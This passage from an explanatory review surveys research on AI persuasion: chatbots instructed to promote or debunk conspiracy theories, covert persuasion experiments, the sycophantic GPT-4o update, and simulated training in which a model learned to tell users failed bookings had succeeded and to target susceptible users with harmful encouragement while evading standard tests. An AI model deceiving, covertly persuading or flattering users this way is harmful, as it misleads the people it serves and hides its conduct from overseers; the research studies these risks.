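| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | −11.0 (−13.3 to −8.7) |
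| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | −17.1 (−21.4 to −12.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | −25.3 (−31.1 to −19.4) |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | −18.5 (−22.9 to −14.1) |

In the first two experiments, neither debunking conspiracy theories nor promoting them was clearly more persuasive. Promotion moved people 1.5 points further than debunking in the first experiment (95 percent confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), and debunking moved them 1.0 point further in the second (−1.7 to 3.6). With these models, neither side is therefore likely to have an advantage of more than about four points.

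Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people further toward the theory than away from it, while Gemini moved them further away. If people had a strong general tendency to move one way, all three models should have shown a difference in the same direction. Gemini's result is partly explained by the fact that it tried to promote the theory in only 88 percent of the conversations that called for it. The fourth newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories.

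Equal changes in points may not be equal effects, because participants in the first experiment started at about 55 and could rise by 45 points or fall by 55. Promotion raised belief by about 30 percent of the available distance, and debunking lowered it by about 22 percent of the available distance. In the rule from the worked calculation, these would be step sizes of 0.30 and 0.22, so belief would be easier to raise than to lower. Whether to compare points or proportions depends on what people mean by their ratings, which can't be determined from this experiment.

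### Large changes, corrections and posts

Debunking and promotion differed more in how belief changes were distributed across participants than in the average change. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for promotion. Promotion more often produced small changes. It seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon a theory they believed almost completely. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern.

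Some of this difference may come from the scale. People who started above 60 had no room to rise by 40 points, and with an average of 55, they probably outnumbered the people who started below 40 and had no room to fall that far. Large changes could still matter a great deal to a planner like the one in the worked calculation, which earned extra reward only from users near an extreme. A method that moved a few people a long way could be worth more to that planner than one that moved everyone slightly.

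Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could reverse the beliefs they had induced. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that it might have given them false information, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, one participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

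The induced beliefs therefore showed no hysteresis within a single sitting. But participants received the correction immediately, along with a warning that the first chatbot had misled them. Users of a deceptive system would rarely get such a warning. Everyone whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory also received a correction, so the experiments can't show how long an uncorrected belief would have lasted.

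In the fourth experiment, after people had talked to a debunking chatbot, a second chatbot corrected any false claims the first had made, and the effect of the debunking remained. The second chatbot didn't argue that the conspiracy theory was true, so this isn't the reverse of correcting a chatbot that had promoted the theory. A fair comparison would give people who had talked to either kind of chatbot equally strong arguments for the other side, then measure their beliefs again weeks later.

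There is better evidence that debunking lasts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, three of the same researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and that the effect remained two months later. *Science* published the study and has since issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as described and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset.

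Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original paper, but the reduction in belief is still about 20 percent and lasts two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The problems therefore seem to have had little effect on the main finding.

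Debunking had its clearest advantage over promotion in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Promotion raised the proportion willing to share a supporting post by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. The increase with Gemini was about 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

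Differences in belief don't explain this gap, because it also appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the chatbot's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that may be false, perhaps because it could harm their reputation. Nobody published these posts, so real sharing might differ. If it doesn't, promoting conspiracy theories could change many people's private beliefs while adding relatively little to what other users see in their feeds.

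### Requiring accurate claims

In the third experiment, the instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. An automated fact-checker rated 22.8 percent of the promoting chatbot's supporting claims false with the standard GPT-4o, but only 5.9 percent with the accuracy instruction. For the debunking chatbot, the share barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.0 percent.

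The instruction weakened promotion in two ways. In 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the chatbot did not argue for it. It often presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory instead, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's.

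A rough calculation separates the two. If the conversations that lowered belief contributed −2.1 points (0.148 × −14.4) to the overall average of 4.6, the others must have raised belief by about 7.8 points on average. Weaker arguments would then explain about 4 points of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6, and conversations in which the chatbot didn't promote the theory about 3. This assumes that the theories the chatbot declined to promote were otherwise no harder to argue for than the rest, which may not be true.

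A conversation now moved people about 0.1 of the available distance toward belief and 0.2 of the available distance toward disbelief. These happen to match the two step sizes in the worked calculation, but they don't show asymmetric updating here, because that would require equally strong messages on both sides. The model had fewer arguments it could use for belief, so moving people that way would take more conversations, even though the participants had not become harder to persuade. The need for more conversations affects a planner the same way whether it comes from the user or from restrictions on the model.

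Requiring a planner to make only accurate claims does not change the reward it gets from converting users. If users bring in much more reward after conversion, as Bob does in the model by Carroll and colleagues, the planner might still convert them with accurate claims, given enough time.

Accurate claims can also mislead. In each experiment, Costello and colleagues looked separately at the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories and ranked in the top quarter for accuracy. These still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A chatbot can select suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explains them, so checking each claim won't necessarily reveal a misleading argument.

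Models that made more false claims did not persuade people more. When promoting a theory, Gemini made false claims 88.6 percent of the time, Grok 82.1 percent and Claude 40.7 percent, yet Claude raised belief the most. GPT-5.2 made false claims only 3.6 percent of the time. When asked to promote a theory, it tried to do so in 21.4 percent of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5 percent. These conversations lowered belief by 14.0 points on average. Nobody had told GPT-5.2 to be accurate, so its developer's training or safeguards had already made promotion difficult.

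If accurate evidence is what makes debunking easy, chatbots should find it harder to debunk theories about very recent events, when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested debunking on theories about the first attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk. Debunking lowered belief by about 7 points in each case, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The effect was smaller than in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, as the explanation predicts, but the studies recruited different people and used different comparisons.

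### Unequal shifts among voters

Elections offer a test in which both sides can make accurate claims. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preference more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

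Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Trump and Harris voters both moved toward the opposing candidate after talking with a chatbot that supported that candidate. The two groups shifted by different amounts, but this doesn't establish that one was easier to persuade.

The models may have argued better for some candidates than for others. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know" and spread uneven inaccuracies even when the instructions require truthfulness. In the conspiracy experiments, too, the side with the larger effect varied by model.

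One candidate's supporters may also have had more room to raise their ratings than the other's. Suppose one group rates the opposing candidate at 10 out of 100 on average, and the other group rates theirs at 40. If a conversation moves everyone's rating 5 percent of the way to 100, the first group's average will rise by 4.5 points and the second's by 3, even though both groups respond by the same rule.

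Other experiments suggest that how much room people have to move can matter. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used AI to debunk claims of fraud in the 2020 US election among 1,802 Republicans, and those who believed the claims most strongly moved furthest. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the position it argued for, but 3.7 points among those who agreed more. The researchers say the smaller advantage may partly reflect "less room for change".

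The remaining explanation is that some voters are easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues found that AI could move some people's beliefs about conspiracy theories much further than others'. The expected effects of promotion and debunking on each person added up to 17.5 points for the quarter who were hardest to move and 39.1 for the easiest quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political identification and conservatism were not reliably associated with how easily people moved. This is some evidence against the idea that one party's voters are generally easier to persuade, though people may respond differently when the topic is a candidate they support.

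Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing supporters who initially rated the opposing candidate the same, and by using arguments that neutral readers had judged equally strong. Any remaining difference would be better evidence of asymmetric updating.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, participants agreed to discuss a topic, and the researchers wanted to change participants' minds about it. AI is very persuasive in that setting. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with several groups of people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them 4.6 points further. In a separate test, AI was more than three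 times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI sent 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's advantage therefore depends on people being willing to read long replies about the topic.

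Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot app with many features of commercial ones, and participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. If a person had no initial view, the chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

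Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.07), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by an estimated 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

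Few conversations offered an opening to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to work, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it in a conversation. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's app, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end of the study. For comparison, Anthropic found that only about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms.

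The rarity of covert persuasion explains only part of why it had less effect than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved the people it reached by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert messages were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose usual topics offered more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many conversations containing it as those whose topics offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

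Timing may also exaggerate the difference. Participants rated their attitudes immediately after the open conversation, while those in the covert group might last have read about basic income days or weeks earlier. The estimated covert effect was 0.099 for people who had an opening within a day of the final survey and 0.059 for those who had one within a week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the pattern only suggests that the effect fades. If it does, a planner would have to keep finding openings to maintain a change.

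The experiment also shows that the direction in which people move more easily can differ between an open conversation and ordinary use. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations against it, but moved opponents only 0.22 toward it. Covert persuasion had the opposite pattern, moving supporters 0.022 against it and opponents 0.057 toward it. The chatbot could more easily work arguments for basic income into other topics, mentioning the policy in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for it and 1.8 when arguing against it.

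The covert effects are too small to show a reliable difference between them, and Velez and colleagues made both comparisons after seeing the data. Still, the number of natural openings separately affects how hard it is to push people in each direction. A planner that learned from ordinary conversations might push toward whichever view was easier to bring up, even if people would move further toward the other view in a long discussion.

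### How users rated the chatbots

Researchers also chose the direction of persuasion in the election, policy and basic-income experiments. A planner would choose whichever direction earned more reward, and a chatbot's reward could depend on users' ratings and whether they return.

In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5 and the debunking chatbot's 3.84. They also found the promoting chatbot less adversarial and said it gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion may have seemed friendlier because participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible. The second experiment gave similar results. However, debunking chatbots received higher overall ratings when the researchers pooled all four experiments and included only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, so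 the preference for promotion may not be general.

Even if people reliably preferred conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, this would not establish a payoff asymmetry, because a chatbot could benefit from that preference whether or not anyone believed the theories. A payoff asymmetry would also require people to rate later conversations more highly, or have more of them, once they believed.

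In the basic-income experiment, people whose chatbot covertly tried to persuade them found it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than did people who had only the unmodified chatbot. The covert group was also about 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend their chatbot or keep using it. Their actual use didn't fall detectably, but the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

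This chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. No group had a chatbot that covertly supported their view, though such a chatbot might have annoyed fewer people. If so, a chatbot rewarded for ratings or continued use could earn more reward by agreeing with its users than by trying to change their minds.

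## Chatbots that strengthen what users already believe

If people give a chatbot better ratings when it agrees with them, the easier direction to push them differs from user to user. The chatbot can please one person by supporting their suspicion of vaccines and another by supporting their trust in vaccines. Researchers call the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*.

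Training on user approval can make a chatbot sycophantic even if it doesn't plan ahead. Suppose many users describe business plans that have a serious flaw. If 12 percent of them give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises the plan, and 8 percent to a reply that explains the flaw, training on thumbs-ups will make praise more common. This reward comes immediately and depends on what users already believe, so the chatbot gets no extra reward if the praise also makes them more certain.

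### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed.

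The update did well in most pre-release tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. User approval was therefore both part of the training reward and a main reason for the release. A test that measures much the same thing as the reward is unlikely to reveal a problem with the reward.

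In its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). As with clickbait, longer-term feedback would help only if people eventually tired of flattery.

### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn if its developer trained it mainly on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, and repeated three steps:

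1. The model talks with simulated users, and another language model supplies their ratings.
2. The researchers select the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage such users.

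These experiments assumed that every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users doing so. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. It distinguished the two groups by short descriptions of users' backgrounds, which hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

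Training on user feedback can reward a model for targeting even a small minority of users. Suppose that 2 out of 100 users approve only of harmful encouragement, and the other 98 approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets 2. A model that can recognise the two susceptible users can get all 100 by encouraging only those two. Without information about users, it would do best to give everyone good advice. Williams and colleagues note that models usually have no information about the paid annotators who rate their replies, which makes individual annotators harder to target.

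In the worked calculation, a campaign with a fixed goal could save effort by targeting people who were easy to persuade. Training on approval led to similar targeting without anyone asking for it. But the susceptible users in the therapy setting already wanted to do the harmful thing, so they were easy to please rather than easy to persuade. Each conversation also ended after one reply.

Another setting did reward the model for changing people. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. This setup had a horizon of only two steps, and Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

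Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. In the booking setting, the false confirmations stopped when another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

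The simulated users' ratings followed from the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward the same behaviour, or whether a chatbot could recognise those people. More generally, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research describing simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users" in tests of AI agents.

### What real users reward

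Experiments with real people confirm that users can prefer chatbots that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated its responses 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than those given a non-sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged their political beliefs.

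But people don't seem to want unlimited agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as those on the market with a much more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last result was only marginally significant. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found that all were sycophantic, with no significant trend in average sycophancy since 2024.

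These results are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then falls. However, Conlon and Schwardmann studied mostly economic decisions, and people may want more support in a quarrel with a friend. A minority of users could also reward extreme agreement even if the average user does not, and a model that adapts to each user could learn to agree that strongly only with that minority.

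### When growing more certain is entrenchment

A belief can grow stronger for good reasons. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia and asks a chatbot that answers such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. If the chatbot agrees, they should become about 98 percent sure. If it would have agreed with any answer, its agreement is no evidence, and they should stay at 70 percent. Becoming 98 percent sure in that case would be entrenchment, even though the belief is true.

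Greater certainty alone therefore isn't evidence of entrenchment. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge statements before and after reading an AI response. In 28.7 percent of cases, the AI agreed with a participant and the participant became more certain. Half of the statements were factual claims, and the AI was always correct about these, so anyone it made surer by agreeing became surer of something true. The proportion of correct judgements rose from 63.3 to 80.0 percent.

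He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a statistical test for entrenchment. People who update rationally shouldn't be able to predict which way their beliefs will move next, because they should already have taken account of anything that would let them predict it. The test fits a line to many cases:

change in belief = β₁ × initial belief + β₀ + error

The *Martingale Score* is the slope, β₁, which should be zero if updating is rational. Suppose people who start at 30 percent end at 25 on average, and people who start at 70 end at 75. The slope is 0.25, and a positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. He and colleagues applied the test to language models' reasoning, not to people. They found positive slopes across many models and subjects, and higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts.

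Using this test on people requires care, because a positive slope can also come from underconfidence. Suppose that people who say they are 70 percent sure are right 90 percent of the time. If they then see conclusive proof of whether they are right, their average belief rises from 70 to 90 percent. The slope is positive even though everyone responded correctly to the evidence.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents, adds a second measure that compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). For a rational updater, the two amounts are equal on average. If someone goes from 50 to 90 percent in one jump, their movement is 0.16 and their uncertainty also falls by 0.16. If they get there in four steps of 10 points,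 their uncertainty falls by the same amount, but their movement is only 0.04. One such path could be luck, but if most people in a group climb this steadily, they are probably becoming certain too easily.

Beliefs that don't move are also hard to interpret. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 answers from 240 people who had worked with an AI and found that their reported beliefs often did not change at all. These people may have been resisting the evidence, or just rounding their answers or not bothering to move the slider.

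### Experiments on sycophantic replies

In Cheng and colleagues' study of real conflicts, people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked with the other chatbot. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Every group used a chatbot, so the sycophantic one may have raised people's conviction, or the other may have lowered it. The researchers also couldn't check who had been in the right.

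In a second experiment, participants imagined being someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. Those who read a sycophantic response rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read a critical one. This is better evidence of unwarranted conviction, although people may react differently to real conflicts. The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

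Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts from the sycophantic chatbots increased users' certainty, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore be warm toward users without making them more certain if it presented facts from both sides. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models given no instructions to agree or disagree had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

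The strongest evidence that ordinary chatbots don't generally make people more extreme comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. About 1,500 people made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as how much money to invest or to give to a stranger. They first said which way they leaned, then either decided alone or talked with a chatbot for a few minutes. On average, 62 percent of the considerations the standard chatbot raised supported the participant's initial leaning.

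Yet the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between them. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3 percent had expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings apart. The more sycophantic chatbot raised supporting considerations 77 percent of the time and left the gap about the same as without a chatbot.

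The standard chatbot probably reduced the gap because 38 percent of the considerations it raised opposed what the user was leaning toward, and some of these were new to the user. Participants became more confident in their decisions, but they also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of the extra confidence was warranted. The experiment tested only short conversations about unfamiliar problems, so it doesn't rule out entrenchment in someone who discusses the same belief with a chatbot daily for months.

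People can also become more certain when a chatbot supplies only examples that fit their ideas. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone might guess that they increased by two. A chatbot that shows 8-10-12 appears to confirm this guess, while 2-8-14 would refute it. Participants saw three sequences in all and rated their confidence after each.

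| How the AI chose sequences | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As GPT-5.1 did by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had almost the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Every sequence it was supposed to show was a valid example of the rule. Participants went wrong by treating examples chosen to fit their guess as an independent test of it. Confidence rose only slightly, however, and the more striking difference is how much it fell when people saw random examples.

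### Delusional spirals in rational users

Some people have become convinced of bizarre ideas during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. Case reports can't show how often chatbots cause these beliefs, or what would have happened to the same people without one. Chandra and colleagues therefore ask only whether sycophancy could produce a delusional spiral even in someone who reasons perfectly from what they assume.

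In their model, a user is trying to decide which of two claims is true and initially gives each a 50 percent chance. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of supporting the true claim and a 40 percent chance of supporting the false one.
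3. The chatbot reports one fact. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the user's statement, even if the chatbot has to invent it, while an impartial reply reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. A simulated user reaches 99 percent confidence in a claim after 12 more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became that confident in the false claim. This was significantly more common even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the false claim, and the other half became equally convinced of the true one, though their reasons were no better.

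The chatbot has no preferred claim and makes no plans. A user who leans one way is more likely to say so, the reply strengthens that leaning, and the user becomes more likely to repeat it. If every reply is sycophantic, a user who is 60 percent confident in a claim moves to about 69 percent if they state it and falls to 50 if they state the other. The average, weighted by how likely the user is to state each claim, is 61.5 percent, so the Martingale Score would detect the drift.

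The score can miss a similar process. Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that draws its examples at random from the user's stated hypothesis. They prove that the average belief across users doesn't change, although individual users become more certain, some of the truth and others of a falsehood. The average change is zero at every starting belief, so the slope is also zero.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduces the number of spirals but doesn't prevent them. If a user states the false claim, at least one of the two facts will support it 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a fact chosen at random. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore support a false belief more often than not without inventing anything.

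Chandra and colleagues also simulated informed users, who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is as they talk. Spirals became much rarer, but moderately sycophantic chatbots still caused more of them than impartial ones did. Very sycophantic chatbots that could invent facts were less dangerous, because users soon noticed and stopped trusting them. Informed users spiralled more often with a chatbot limited to true facts than with one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

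If informed users' initial assumptions about chatbots are correct on average, probability theory implies that at most 1 percent of those who reach 99 percent confidence can be wrong. These unlucky users have a false belief, but it isn't entrenched in the sense used here, because they responded correctly to the evidence they had. The limit doesn't apply to users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Even a very low rate of error could affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

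### The lock-in hypothesis

Sycophancy can strengthen opposite beliefs in different people, so it tends to keep their views apart. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) considers a process that instead leads everyone to the same mistaken belief. An AI system learns from its users' beliefs, passes what it has learned back to them, and then learns from them again.

In their Bayesian model, each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity with random error. The AI combines all the users' current beliefs and tells everyone the result. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

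Let N be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.2 means treating someone else's evidence as worth a fifth of what they claim. The group fails to converge on the true value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 users and both levels of trust are 0.2. One unit of a user's evidence adds 0.2 units to the AI's confidence and then 0.04 units to the confidence of each of the 100 users, for a total of 4 units. The recycled evidence multiplies each round, while new measurements add only a fixed amount, so early errors outweigh everything users learn later. If this total is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the early errors and the group converges on the truth.

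With 100 users, trust only has to exceed 0.1 in each direction. This threshold is lower for larger groups, although Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person may also shrink as the group grows. "False" here means any value that isn't exactly right, so the error may be small. If 100 users each make an initial measurement with a typical error of 10 units, their average will typically be off by about 1 unit. In the model, errors are no more likely in one direction than the other, because the direction depends on chance in the early measurements.

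Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a language model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, even when it started evenly divided. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, however, and gave them no new outside evidence, though such evidence might break the loop in reality.

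For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. The main analysis covered 167,062 users over about a year and measured the diversity of concepts in their messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity on these subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers tracked the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six estimates pointed to lower diversity after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

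Changes in who used the site, and for what, could explain part of the fall. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little. The overall trends came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. In WildChat, they found that requests to generate text rose from 22.8 to 55.3 percent of conversations, while requests for help with research fell from 22.7 to 11.3 percent. They also warn that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and automated requests. Qiu and colleagues had removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, but some may have remained.

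Gradual changes of this kind don't easily explain sudden bends in the trend. But a new version could cause a bend without learning anything from users. If it refused more political questions, for example, people might stop asking them. It might also immediately attract different users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they aren't certain what caused the drops.

Less variety in people's messages doesn't necessarily mean less variety in their beliefs, and a fall in diversity may stop well before lock-in. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated writers who use AI and found that the diversity of their language fell at first and then levelled off. Diversity remained about three times as high with full personalisation as with none.

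An AI company could test for the feedback loop directly by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learn from recent user conversations, then randomly assigning users to one or the other. If the loop is real, the beliefs of people using the version that learns from conversations should become more alike than those of people using the other version.

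## Objectives and constraints meant to remove the incentive

Training without any data from users would break such a loop, but feeds and chatbots need feedback from users to be useful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the feedback while removing the reward for changing people. Ranking posts by what users say they want changes what the system is rewarded for, and requiring accurate claims makes it harder to move people in some directions, but neither limits how far a system may move someone. Other proposals penalise the change itself, choose which version of the person scores the system, or give the system no credit for the change.

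### Penalising departures from safe shifts

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. Preferences are invisible, so the method infers them from past sessions:

1. A neural network reads the lists of items a user saw and the choices they made, and estimates their current preferences.
2. A formula, which the designers assume in advance, turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users chose.
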